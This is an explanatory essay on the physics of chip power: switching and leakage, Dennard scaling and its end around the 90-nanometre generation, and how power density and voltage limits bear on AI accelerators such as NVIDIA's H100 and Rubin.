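# The end of Dennard scaling and whether power density will limit AI accelerators

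## How a chip turns power into speed and heat

For about thirty years, engineers could shrink transistors to make chips faster with little increase in heat per unit area. That stopped working in the mid-2000s, and processor clock speeds stalled. Will heat removal, power delivery or memory bandwidth now stall AI chips and clusters in the same way? How a chip uses electricity explains both the earlier stall and the present concern.

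### Transistors, clocks and cores

A transistor is a tiny switch controlled by voltage. When the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, rises above a level called the threshold voltage, current can flow between its other two terminals. When the gate voltage is removed, the current almost stops. A few transistors wired together make a logic circuit that follows a fixed rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". A wire at the chip's supply voltage represents a 1, and a wire at zero volts represents a 0. Adders, multipliers and on-chip memories are very large arrangements of such circuits, and they sit on a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.

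Signals take time to pass through a chain of logic, so the chip uses a clock to coordinate its steps. The clock is a voltage that rises and falls at a steady rate, and one rise and fall is a clock cycle. Once per cycle, storage circuits capture the results of the last step and feed them into the next one. At 3 gigahertz, a cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond, and every chain of logic between two storage circuits has to settle within that time. A core is a block of circuitry that reads and carries out its own stream of instructions. A chip may have one core or many.

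### What switching costs

Every wire on a chip, along with the transistor gates attached to it, has some capacitance, so charge has to flow in before the voltage can rise. If the capacitance is *C* and the supply voltage is *V*, raising the wire from 0 to *V* takes a charge of *CV*. The supply delivers all of that charge at the full voltage, so it provides *CV*² of energy. The wire stores only ½*CV*², because its own voltage averages half of *V* while it charges. Abraham (2020) works through the integral in *Design for Low Power*, a University of Texas lecture, and shows that the other half becomes heat in the transistor that charged the wire. When the wire drops back to 0, its charge flows to ground and the stored half becomes heat as well. Each full cycle therefore turns *CV*² of energy into heat. A transistor with less resistance would not reduce this amount, because the resistance cancels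 out of the calculation.

Multiply that cost by the number of round trips per second, add the current that seeps through transistors that are off, and the result is the standard equation for a chip's power:

*P* = *aCV*²*f* + *V* · *I*(leak)

- *P* is the power in watts.
- *a* is the activity factor, the share of the capacitance that makes a full round trip in an average cycle. It is 1 for the clock wire itself, and Abraham gives 0.1 as typical for ordinary logic.
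- *C* is the total capacitance of the circuits, in farads.
- *V* is the supply voltage.
- *f* is the clock frequency, in cycles per second.
- *I*(leak) is the leakage, the total current through transistors that are switched off.

The first term is switching power and the second is leakage power. A third, smaller loss occurs when both halves of a circuit briefly conduct during a switch. Abraham puts it below 10% of switching power in a well-proportioned design. The same equation also applies to current AI hardware. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a tool that predicts how much power a GPU will draw on AI work, uses it and adds a constant for the other components on the circuit board.

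Abraham's example chip has 200 million transistors and runs at 1.2 volts. Excluding the wires, its switching power is 8.6 milliwatts per megahertz of clock speed, or 8.6 watts at 1 gigahertz. Its leakage power is 38 milliwatts if the designer uses low-leakage transistors nearly everywhere, and 749 milliwatts if the designer uses none. Much of that difference comes from the threshold voltage, since lowering it raises leakage exponentially. In Abraham's figures, low-threshold transistors leak a thousand times as much as high-threshold ones when off. They are also faster, so designers accept the extra leakage on the paths that set the clock speed.

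### Why voltage and clock move together

Voltage is squared in the equation and frequency is not, so lowering the voltage saves more power than slowing the clock by the same proportion. But the voltage can fall only so far at a given clock speed. A transistor at a lower voltage passes less current and takes longer to charge the next wire, so signals start to arrive too late for the next clock tick. The minimum voltage therefore rises with clock speed.

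If an engineer lowers both voltage and clock by 15%, the square of the voltage falls to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of its old value. The lower clock contributes another factor of 0.85, so switching power falls to 0.614 of its old value, a drop of about 39%. Speed drops by 15% at most, and by less if the program spends part of its time waiting for memory. Raising voltage and clock by 15% increases switching power by 52%. When voltage and clock change in proportion, switching power varies as the cube of the clock, as Roth and Martin put it in *(Low) Power and Energy*, lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania.

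Leakage makes the saving smaller. If a 700-watt chip used 600 watts for switching and lost 100 to leakage, and the leakage current stayed the same, the 15% cut would reduce total power by 35%, to about 453 watts. The effect is larger in a table in the University of Cambridge's *Dynamic Frequency and Voltage Scaling Example (DVFS)*. Taking a small circuit from 100 megahertz at 0.8 volts to 400 megahertz at 1.8 volts multiplies its switching power by 20 but its total power by only 9, because leakage makes up most of the total at the slow setting.

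Real GPUs also depart from the cube because their supply voltage can't drop below a fixed minimum. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) explains that once the voltage reaches this minimum, slowing the clock reduces power only in proportion. In its measurements, power rises linearly with clock frequency up to a transition frequency, then curves upwards. *The Joule Point* (2026) reports the same kind of curve across 173 combinations of GPU, workload and test run, and finds that power can grow faster than the cube of the frequency at the steep end. So the 39% holds for a chip running near the top of its range, which is where people tend to run expensive chips. Power also depends on the activity factor. On one GPU in *The Joule Point*, two workloads with the same throughput differed in power by a factor of 2.7.

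Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, so lowering power doesn't always save energy. Halving the clock frequency at the same voltage cuts power by about half, but the program takes twice as long, so the energy for the job hardly changes. *Power Reduction Techniques for Microprocessor Systems* (2005) concludes that phone designers should mostly care about energy, because of the battery, while server designers have to limit power at each instant, because of the temperature.

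### Heat, temperature and power density

A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so the power it draws turns into heat in the resistance of its transistors and wires, except for a tiny amount that leaves in the output signals. A chip that draws 700 watts therefore gives off about 700 watts of heat. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (Atienza, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers rely on this when they use a map of where a chip draws power as the map of heat sources in the heat equations.

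A chip loses heat only when it is hotter than whatever cools it, so it warms up until heat leaves as fast as power comes in. With a given cooling system, the temperature difference grows in proportion to the power. But most processors have to stay below roughly 100 °C, because hot transistors and wires wear out sooner and because leakage rises with temperature. The extra leakage produces more heat, which increases leakage further, so a poorly cooled chip can keep heating itself up.

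Manufacturers translate the temperature limit into a thermal design power, the sustained power that a package and its cooling are specified to handle. For NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, it is 700 watts. The chip enforces the limit itself. As its power approaches the permitted budget, the control circuitry can hold back or lower the clock speed, according to *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026). A chip that reaches its heat limit therefore normally keeps working, but more slowly than its data sheet suggests. Thermal design power is a planning figure, and NVIDIA warns in its documentation that it does not predict how much power a given workload will draw.

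Close to the transistors, a chip's temperature depends on power density, the watts per square centimetre of chip area, because the heat from each patch of silicon has to get out through roughly that patch. Ordinary cooling can easily handle 100 watts spread over 8 square centimetres, but the same 100 watts in a quarter of a square centimetre may overheat the silicon. Total power determines how much current the supply must provide and how much air or water must flow past the chip. Average power density can hide hot spots, since a busy arithmetic block runs hotter than an idle one beside it. Under Dennard scaling, the 1974 rule that underlay thirty years of progress in chips, power density stays constant when a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink by the same factor.

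### Accelerators and their memory

A central processing unit, or CPU, is the processor that runs an operating system. It has to run any kind of program well, including programs full of decisions that can't be predicted, and it uses most of its power on things other than arithmetic. In Roth and Martin's breakdown for IBM's POWER4, a server CPU with two cores, the integer and floating-point units together used 9% of the power. Caches, the circuits that reorder instructions, the clock and the external connections used most of the rest.

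An accelerator gives up that flexibility. It is a chip package built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists largely of multiplying matrices, or big tables of numbers, and it devotes its silicon to doing many multiplications at once. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, originally designed for computer graphics. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* counts 2,500 to 5,000 arithmetic units in a typical modern GPU and notes that each must still fetch its inputs from nearby storage and write its results back. Google's own accelerator, the TPU, avoids much of this traffic. Its multipliers sit in a grid, 256 by 256 in recent versions, and each passes its result directly to its neighbour, so the chip does not need to access memory during a matrix multiplication. A TPU cannot run a word processor, and accelerators still depend on CPUs. In NVIDIA's current systems, according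 to the company, the CPUs direct the data and the order of work while the GPUs execute the models.

The power equation is another reason to build wide. Abraham duplicates an arithmetic circuit and runs each copy at half the original clock speed. The pair does the same work as before, and the slower clock lets the voltage fall to 58% of its old value. The doubled circuit has 2.15 times the capacitance, yet its switching power is 2.15 × 0.58² × 0.5, or 36% of the original. This works only if the job splits into independent parts, which AI arithmetic does very well, and the voltage has room to fall. Without the lower voltage, the doubled circuit would use slightly more power than the single one.

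An accelerator's thousands of arithmetic units must wait if their data arrives late, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package, close enough for a very wide connection. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU, has 288 gigabytes of HBM. NVIDIA's account of the architecture gives its peak bandwidth as up to 22 terabytes per second, though the company's product page lists 19.2. The CPU in the same system reads its own, more ordinary memory at up to 1.2 terabytes per second. Whether HBM is fast enough depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches.

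### From transistor to cluster

Power and heat can impose different limits at different levels. A single transistor is limited by leakage and by how low its supply voltage can go. A die is limited by power density. If running all the circuits on a die at once would exceed its power limit, some must stay off or run slowly, and engineers call these circuits dark silicon.

The package is the assembly that holds one or more dies, connects them to the circuit board and lets the heat out. Rubin's package contains two compute dies, with 336 billion transistors between them, plus the HBM. In its performance projections for one four-GPU system, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts for each Rubin GPU, against 700 for the H100's generation, Hopper. Much of the increase comes from extra silicon. The H100 has a single compute die of about 8.1 square centimetres, while Rubin has two of roughly 8.6 each, about the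 largest that chip-printing equipment can make. If the compute dies took all the power (the memory takes some of it), the density would be about 86 watts per square centimetre for the H100 and about 105 for Rubin. Package power has gone up 2.6 times but power density by only about a fifth, so watts per package overstates how fast the silicon is getting harder to cool.

A rack is the cabinet that holds the packages, with their power supplies, network switches and cooling pipes. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, takes in cooling water at 45 °C, and has a thermal design power of 227 kilowatts at the highest GPU setting. At the rack level, designers have to work out how thick the copper must be and how much water the pipes can carry.

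A cluster is a large group of racks networked together to work on one job. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site has about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site. The biggest sites are now ten times that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 megawatts. How quickly the grid can supply such sites is a separate question from whether the chips and racks inside them can use the power.

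## Dennard scaling: why smaller transistors once ran faster without running hotter

Dennard scaling came out of a search for cheaper memory. In 1970 IBM's research division wanted chips that cost about a thousandth as much per bit as main memory, to replace the fast magnetic drums and disks that filled the gap between main memory and ordinary disk storage. Critchlow (1999) recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that this required features about 1 micrometre across (a thousandth of a millimetre), a fifth of the size IBM was using. Robert Dennard, who had invented the one-transistor memory cell, led a small group in Critchlow's department. Critchlow and Dennard decided to shrink a transistor they already understood rather than design a small one from scratch, and to keep its electric fields the same so that it would be no less reliable. Within days Dennard and a colleague, Fritz Gaensslen, had worked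 out the theory.

When Dennard presented the work at a conference in 1972, many in the audience laughed at the idea of an insulating layer 20 nanometres thick, because engineers then thought 100 nanometres was near the practical limit. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) published the full account in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

### The rule

Dennard scaling applies to MOSFETs, the transistors in almost all digital chips. Current flows through a channel in the silicon from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain. A third terminal, the gate, lies above the channel, with a thin insulator between them. Manufacturers dope the silicon, adding a little of another element to control how it conducts. A depletion region, a zone with almost no mobile charge, surrounds the source and the drain.

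Shortening the channel alone doesn't work, because the drain's depletion region then spreads under the gate. The threshold voltage drops and the transistor becomes hard to switch off, so the depletion regions have to shrink as well. Their width varies roughly as the square root of the voltage divided by the doping. Dividing the voltage by a factor κ and multiplying the doping by κ therefore divides the width by √(κ × κ), which is κ.

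The 1974 rule therefore has these parts, for any κ greater than 1:

- Divide every length by κ, including the thickness of the insulator and of the wires.
- Divide every voltage by κ, including the threshold voltage.
- Multiply the concentration of doping atoms by κ.

An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, and both have fallen by a factor of κ, so the field at each point in the small transistor is the same as at the matching point in the large one. Engineers therefore also call the rule constant-field scaling. Electrons travel a shorter distance at the same speed, and the thinner insulator is under no more electrical stress. The match is not quite exact, because a few voltages come from the silicon itself and do not shrink. Dennard and colleagues compensated by adjusting the voltage that the chip applies to the silicon underneath.

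### From the rule to constant power density

The capacitance of a gate is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by a factor of κ² and the thickness by a factor of κ, so the capacitance falls by a factor of κ. The capacitance of the wires falls by the same factor.

The current through a transistor depends on the ratio of the channel's width to its length, which scaling doesn't change. Thinning the insulator raises the current by a factor of κ. The current also varies with the product of two voltages, and reducing each by a factor of κ lowers the current by a factor of κ². Overall, the current falls by a factor of κ.

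To switch a circuit, that current has to move a charge of *CV*, which takes a time proportional to *CV*/*I*. Capacitance, voltage and current have each fallen by a factor of κ, so the delay also falls by κ, and the clock can run κ times as fast. The transistor's resistance, *V*/*I*, is unchanged, but it has less capacitance to charge.

Power per circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ². The switching term *CV*²*f* gives the same answer: (1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1/κ². The circuit's area also falls by a factor of κ², so power density is unchanged.

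| Quantity | Depends on | Factor | κ = 1.4 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | set by the rule | 1/κ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Supply and threshold voltage | set by the rule | 1/κ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Doping | set by the rule | κ | 1.4 | 5 |
| Electric field | voltage / distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacitance | area / thickness | 1/κ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Current | voltages, shape, thickness | 1/κ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
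| Delay | *CV*/*I* | 1/κ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Energy per switch | *CV*² | 1/κ³ | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Power per circuit | *VI* | 1/κ² | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Circuits per unit area | 1 / area | κ² | 2 | 25 |
| Power density | power / area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fitting κ² times as many circuits into the same area and running them κ times as fast would raise power density by a factor of κ³. The smaller capacitance reduces it by a factor of κ and the lower voltage by κ², so power density stays constant, mostly because of the lower voltage.

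Scaling improves wires less than transistors. Dennard and colleagues calculated that a wire's cross-section falls by κ² while its length falls only by κ, which makes its resistance κ times higher. Its capacitance is κ times lower, so the wire responds no faster than before, and signals on long wires do not speed up as the transistors do. The voltage lost along a power line also grows κ times larger relative to the supply voltage, and each square micrometre of the wire's cross-section carries κ times the current. Dennard and colleagues thought designers could manage this by widening the power lines. According to Critchlow, chipmakers later added thick upper layers of wiring and switched to copper.

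### The test at κ = 5

To check the theory, Dennard and colleagues made two sets of transistors. The larger transistors followed a typical commercial design of the time, with a channel of about 5 micrometres, an insulator of 100 nanometres, a maximum drain voltage of 12 to 15 volts and a threshold voltage of about 2 volts. Scaling this design down by κ = 5 gave the smaller transistors a channel of 1 micrometre, an insulator of 20 nanometres, a supply of 3 volts and a threshold of 0.4 volts.

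They then measured how current varied with drain voltage at several gate voltages, and plotted the small transistor's curves on axes magnified five times. The two transistors' plots looked alike, as the theory predicted. The currents matched exactly, but the researchers put this down partly to luck, because they did not know the length of so short a channel precisely. Larger transistors on the same chip gave a more accurate comparison. Electrons moved about 10% less readily through their more heavily doped silicon, so the current fell slightly more than the rule predicts. The threshold voltage scaled by a factor of five, as predicted.

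This test covered single transistors, and the circuit-level results in the table were calculated. Critchlow points out that, on a chip of the same size, κ = 5 means 25 times as many circuits running five times as fast on the same total power.

The ion-implanted transistor in the paper's title departs slightly from the scaling rule. Dennard and colleagues made this 1-micrometre transistor by shooting doping atoms into the silicon to a controlled depth. Its insulator was 35 nanometres thick, which was thicker than the rule called for and easier to make, and it needed 4 volts instead of 3. They estimated that its lower capacitance would make up for its smaller current, leaving speed and power per circuit about the same as in the strictly scaled version.

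### One generation, three ways

Each generation of manufacturing technology typically cut transistor lengths by about 30%, rather than fivefold, which makes κ about 1.4. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) calculates how such a step changes power density by multiplying four factors: the number of circuits per unit area, the capacitance of each circuit, the square of the supply voltage, and the clock frequency. If leakage is ignored and κ is the square root of 2, or 1.41, the factors are as follows.

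| What designers do | Circuits per area | Capacitance each | Voltage squared | Clock | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voltage by κ | 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Hold the voltage | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Hold the voltage and the clock | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

An imaginary chip with 10 million transistors runs at 200 megahertz and 2.5 volts and uses 30 watts. After one generation of Dennard scaling, a chip of the same size has 20 million transistors, runs at about 280 megahertz and 1.8 volts, and still uses 30 watts. It can do about 2.8 times as much switching per second. If the voltage stays at 2.5, the same increases in transistor count and clock speed take 60 watts. If the clock also stays at 200 megahertz, the chip uses about 42 watts, because it has twice as many transistors, each with 0.71 times the capacitance, so its total capacitance is 41% higher.

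In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) calculates how power density changes when a manufacturer moves an existing design to the next process generation without adding anything to it. The design takes up half the area. If the voltage falls, it also uses half the power, so power density stays the same. If the voltage doesn't fall, the design uses the same power and its power density doubles. Over four generations, power density would rise sixteenfold if the voltage stayed constant, or fourfold if the clock speed stayed constant too.

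With a fixed power budget and a fixed clock, designers can therefore run only 1/1.41, or 71%, of the new chip's transistors at once. Doubling the number of transistors provides 1.4 times as much working circuitry. Taylor (2012), in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, compares this with the industry's move from 65 to 32 nanometres, two generations later. Chips went from four cores to eight at about the same clock speed, though there was room for sixteen. The remaining area is dark silicon, or cache and other circuitry that switches less often.

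The doubling in the table assumes that designers take only the usual 1.4-fold increase in clock speed, but power density could rise further. At constant voltage, the simple transistor equations give a current that rises by a factor of κ, which would let the clock run κ² times as fast. In a formula from an MIT lecture by Fonstad (2009), power density at the maximum clock speed is inversely proportional to the insulator's thickness times the square of the channel length. Shrinking both by a factor of 1.41 therefore multiplies power density by κ³, or 2.8. The speed gain is smaller in real transistors because of their own resistance and because electrons reach a maximum velocity in a strong field. The fields also rise by a factor of κ with each shrink, which damages the insulator sooner.

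### How closely the industry followed the rule

For many years, chipmakers shrank transistors without lowering the voltage. They had settled on 5 volts in the 1970s for compatibility with an older family of logic chips, and customers had invested heavily in 5-volt parts. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* traces microprocessors through four generations at 5 volts, from 2 micrometres in the early 1980s to 0.5 in the mid-1990s. The move from nMOS to CMOS circuits made this possible. Many nMOS circuits drew current even when nothing was switching, while CMOS circuits draw it almost only when they switch, and a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one.

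The industry could make that saving only once. From the 0.5-micrometre generation until the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s, supply voltage fell in proportion to feature size, staying at about 10 volts per micrometre. The industry therefore lowered voltage on Dennard's schedule for only about a decade of the roughly thirty years it spent shrinking transistors.

Power density rose even in that decade. Dennard scaling allows a clock about 1.4 times as fast each generation, but Intel's processors doubled their clock speed. Borkar attributes the difference to better circuits and to designs that did less work in each clock cycle. The capacitance switched per unit area also grew by 30 to 35% a generation. Multiplying that growth by 2 for the faster clock and by 0.49 for the lower voltage gives a rise in power density of about 30% a generation, even with voltage falling exactly as planned.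 By the 0.6-micrometre generation, power density had passed that of a kitchen hot plate. In Horowitz and colleagues' data, it rose by a factor of 30 in total.

The historical record is a poor test of whether the rule was correct, because designers pushed chips beyond what the rule allowed at constant power density. Much of the extra power was manageable while the voltage kept falling.

### Moore's law and Koomey's trend

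Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, though people often use the term for the whole run of faster and cheaper chips. As Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) recount in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Gordon Moore wrote in 1965 that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. He never said that computing performance doubles every 18 months. His law is an observation about manufacturing and cost, whereas Dennard scaling describes what happens to speed and power if the components shrink in a particular way.

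Transistor counts can grow without Dennard scaling. They grew through the 5-volt years, when voltage did not scale, and have kept growing since Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, up to the 336 billion in NVIDIA's Rubin. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Dennard scaling made Moore's law possible because a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise have melted, which is too strong as a general claim. Without Dennard scaling, a chipmaker can't keep adding transistors, switch all of them at rising speed, and hold power density constant at the same time.

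Koomey's trend, sometimes called Koomey's law, describes how the energy efficiency of computers has improved. Koomey and colleagues measured efficiency as the number of computations a machine can do in an hour at full load, divided by the electricity it uses in that hour. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The record starts with ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer, and efficiency doubled every 1.35 years from then until 1958, long before anyone was shrinking MOSFETs, so Dennard scaling can't explain the whole trend.

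Dennard scaling fits the later part of the historical efficiency trend fairly well. It cuts energy per switch by a factor of 2.8 each generation, enough to double efficiency one and a half times. Borkar takes a generation to last two to three years, so efficiency should double every 1.3 to 2 years if each computation needs the same number of switches. Koomey and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.52 years for personal computers from 1975 to 2009. With the voltage held constant, energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.4 each generation, and efficiency should take four to six years to double.

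Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, later looked at the years after 2000 separately and found that energy efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, a rate he attributes to the end of Dennard scaling. The efficiency of supercomputers has doubled at a similar rate. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best efficiency doubles every 2.29 years. Its sample was 9,682 machines in the TOP500 rankings of 2008 to 2023, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. In *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the efficiency of the best machine rises from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years.

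All of these rates are slower than the old trend but faster than smaller transistors at a constant voltage would give, so some of the improvement must come from elsewhere. The supercomputer rankings, for instance, include a growing number of machines with GPUs, which use less energy per operation than CPUs.

### The part that does not scale

Dennard and colleagues recorded one clear failure of the rule. Below the threshold voltage, a transistor's current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, and reducing the current tenfold took the same number of millivolts in the small transistor as in the large one. That number depends on temperature, because the current consists of electrons with enough thermal energy to get past the barrier under the gate, and shrinking a transistor does not change their energy.

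In principle, an engineer could restore the scaling by dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well. For κ = 5, that would mean cooling the chip from room temperature to about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. Dennard and colleagues noted that electrons would then move much more easily, which would upset the scaling of the current. They concluded that designers of chips for room temperature and above would have to accept the problem. They worried about it mainly in dynamic memory, which stores each bit as a small charge that leakage drains away.

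Threshold voltages had room to fall in 1974. Borkar assumes that current changes tenfold for every 80 millivolts of gate voltage at 30 °C. At that rate, lowering the gate from a 2-volt threshold to zero would reduce the current by a factor of 10²⁵, far more than any circuit needs. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, the reduction is a factor of 10⁵. Another generation of ordinary scaling would lower the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.28 volts and multiply each transistor's leakage by about thirty.

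## Why supply voltage stopped falling

By about 2005, the supply voltage of processors had fallen to 1.2 volts, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*. Since then it has fallen much more slowly, mainly because of the threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold voltage multiplies leakage, but if it stays the same, reducing the supply voltage makes the chip slower.

### Leakage and the 60-millivolt limit

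Leakage consists of the few electrons with enough thermal energy to cross the barrier between the source and drain of a transistor that is off. The number of electrons above an energy *E* falls exponentially with *E*, in proportion to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Dividing *kT* by the charge of an electron, *q*, gives a voltage of about 26 millivolts at room temperature.

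Raising the barrier by 26 millivolts therefore cuts leakage by a factor of e, or about 2.72. A tenfold cut takes 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts. The subthreshold swing is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor* (2025) gives its ideal value as (*kT*/*q*) ln 10. This value doesn't depend on the transistor's dimensions, which is why Dennard's group found the same swing in their small and large transistors.

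Real transistors have a larger swing because the drain and the silicon under the channel also affect the barrier, which weakens the gate's control. The 80 millivolts that Borkar assumed at 30 °C become 100 at 100 °C. Gonzalez et al. (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, model a circuit's leakage using its transistor width, the current that would leak at a threshold of zero, the threshold voltage and the swing. With the first two combined into one current, *I*₀, the relation is:

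*I*(leak) = *I*₀ × 10^(−*V*(th)/*S*)

*V*(th) is the threshold voltage and *S* is the swing, both in millivolts.

Borkar started with a transistor that has a threshold of 450 millivolts and leaks about 1 nanoampere per micrometre of width at 30 °C. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 10^(100/80), or about 18. At 100 °C the same cut multiplies it by only 10, but if *I*₀ stays the same, the transistor already leaks about 13 times as much before the cut as it does at 30 °C.

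For a whole chip, the extra leakage power can easily exceed the reduction in switching power. A hot 700-watt chip running at 1 volt might use 600 watts for switching and lose 100 to leakage. If its designers lower both the supply and threshold voltages by 0.1 volts, switching power falls by a factor of 0.81, to 486 watts. But leakage current rises tenfold, so leakage power at 0.9 volts is 900 watts. The chip then uses 1,386 watts, almost twice the original 700.

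Borkar predicted this in 1999. He assumed that threshold voltages would fall by 15% per generation, half as fast as Dennard scaling requires, and that each micrometre of transistor width would leak five times as much. A die of fixed size would also hold about 50% more transistor width, so its leakage current would grow 7.5 times. Because supply voltage would fall too, leakage power would rise by less, about fivefold per generation, while switching power stayed constant. At that rate, 0.1 watts of leakage becomes 12.5 watts in three generations and more than 300 in five.

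### What a fixed threshold does to the supply voltage

A transistor's current when it is on depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. A common approximation for the highest clock speed is:

*f* ∝ (*V* − *V*(th))^α / *V*

The exponent α is 2 for old transistors with long channels and about 1.3 for short ones, in which electrons reach their maximum velocity.

With a threshold voltage of 0.3 volts and an α of 1.3, lowering the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 cuts the clock speed by 31%. A new generation of transistors was supposed to be about 43% faster, and 1.43 × 0.69 is 0.99, so the lower voltage would cancel the gain. At 0.5 volts, each switch takes a quarter of the energy it takes at 1 volt, but the chip runs at only 39% of its 1-volt speed, and at 0.4 volts that falls to 20%.

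Designers can still lower the supply voltage if they accept a slower chip, but they can no longer lower it each generation and gain speed at the same time. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2005 that once the threshold voltage is fixed, changing the supply voltage only trades energy against performance.

The tradeoff between speed and energy gets much worse when the supply voltage falls below the transistors' threshold voltage. Circuits can still work there, using leakage current as their signal, but Horowitz and colleagues estimated that such machines run 100 to 1,000 times slower than an efficient low-voltage design and only halve the energy per operation, approximately.

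### Choosing the two voltages together

Under Dennard scaling, the size of the transistor determined both the supply voltage and the threshold voltage. Horowitz and colleagues argued that designers should instead choose the two voltages to minimise energy at the speed they want. A lower threshold makes a circuit faster, so designers can reduce the supply voltage to save switching power without slowing the clock. But a lower threshold also increases leakage, and at some point the extra leakage power exceeds the switching power saved.

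An imaginary chip with a supply of 1 volt and a threshold of 0.3 volts uses 100 watts for switching and 5 watts for leakage. The table shows its power at other thresholds if designers adjust the supply to keep the clock speed the same. The values come from the two formulas above, with a swing of 100 millivolts.

| Threshold (V) | Supply for the same clock (V) | Switching (W) | Leakage (W) | Total (W) |
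|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.21 | 146 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 79 | 14 | 93 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 60 | 39 | 99 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 43 | 104 | 147 |

Total power is lowest at a threshold voltage of about 0.235 volts, where leakage power is roughly a quarter of switching power. Horowitz and colleagues cite a more careful calculation by Nose and Sakurai, who found that leakage at the optimum is about 30% of active power. Energy changes by less than 10% when leakage is anywhere between 20% and 100% of active power. Horowitz and colleagues concluded that the heavy leakage of fast chips was intentional, because a less leaky chip of the same speed would have used more power overall.

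They also calculated the best voltages for an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, made with 90-nanometre technology and running at 80 °C. The best threshold was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. The threshold rises as the supply falls because switching takes less energy and each clock cycle lasts longer, so the same leakage would make up too much of the total energy. Dennard scaling, however, requires the threshold to fall with the supply. In the same calculation, a small increase in performance takes about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

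The optimum depends on how busy the circuit is. If a unit works only 1% of the time and its designers can't cut its power when it is idle, its leakage should be 100 times lower than that of a unit that is always busy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that this requires raising the threshold voltage by about 160 millivolts. The supply voltage must then rise by about 40% to maintain speed, which doubles the energy of each operation. An accelerator whose arithmetic units are busy most of the time can use lower thresholds.

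In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), Robert Dennard, Cai and Kumar placed the turning point at the 90-nanometre generation, when fast chips ran at 1 to 1.2 volts and leakage at high temperature had become a significant part of their power. The threshold voltage had reached its best value for that supply voltage. Lowering both voltages in the next generation would have raised total power for a given performance.

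Manufacturing differences made it even harder to lower the supply voltage. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, leakage varied about tenfold between chips, equivalent to a difference of about 100 millivolts in threshold voltage on a hot chip. If designers raise every threshold by 100 millivolts to keep the leakiest chips within their limit, the other chips become slower and need a higher supply voltage to compensate. In their model, a process without this variation would use half as much energy per operation at the same performance. Random differences between individual transistors also made on-chip memory cells unreliable at low voltage, and further shrinking made this worse.

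### The insulator reaches five atoms

Current also began to leak through the gate insulator. Dennard scaling required the insulator to become thinner along with the rest of the transistor. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how Intel thinned its silicon dioxide from about 100 nanometres to 1.2, or five atoms, by the 90-nanometre generation of 2003. In quantum mechanics, an electron's position is spread out like a wave. This wave extended across the thinned layer, so some electrons tunnelled through, appearing on the far side without needing the energy to climb over the barrier. Electrons had begun to trickle through the insulator in chips made in 2001, and within two years the current was about 100 times stronger.

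Intel did not thin the gate insulator further for its 65-nanometre generation. Without a thinner insulator, the gate couldn't control the channel as strongly as a shorter transistor requires.

The gate acts on the channel through its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, *k*, divided by the insulator's thickness. *k* measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and silicon dioxide has a *k* of about 4. A material with twice that value gives the same capacitance at twice the thickness, and the extra thickness reduces tunnelling.

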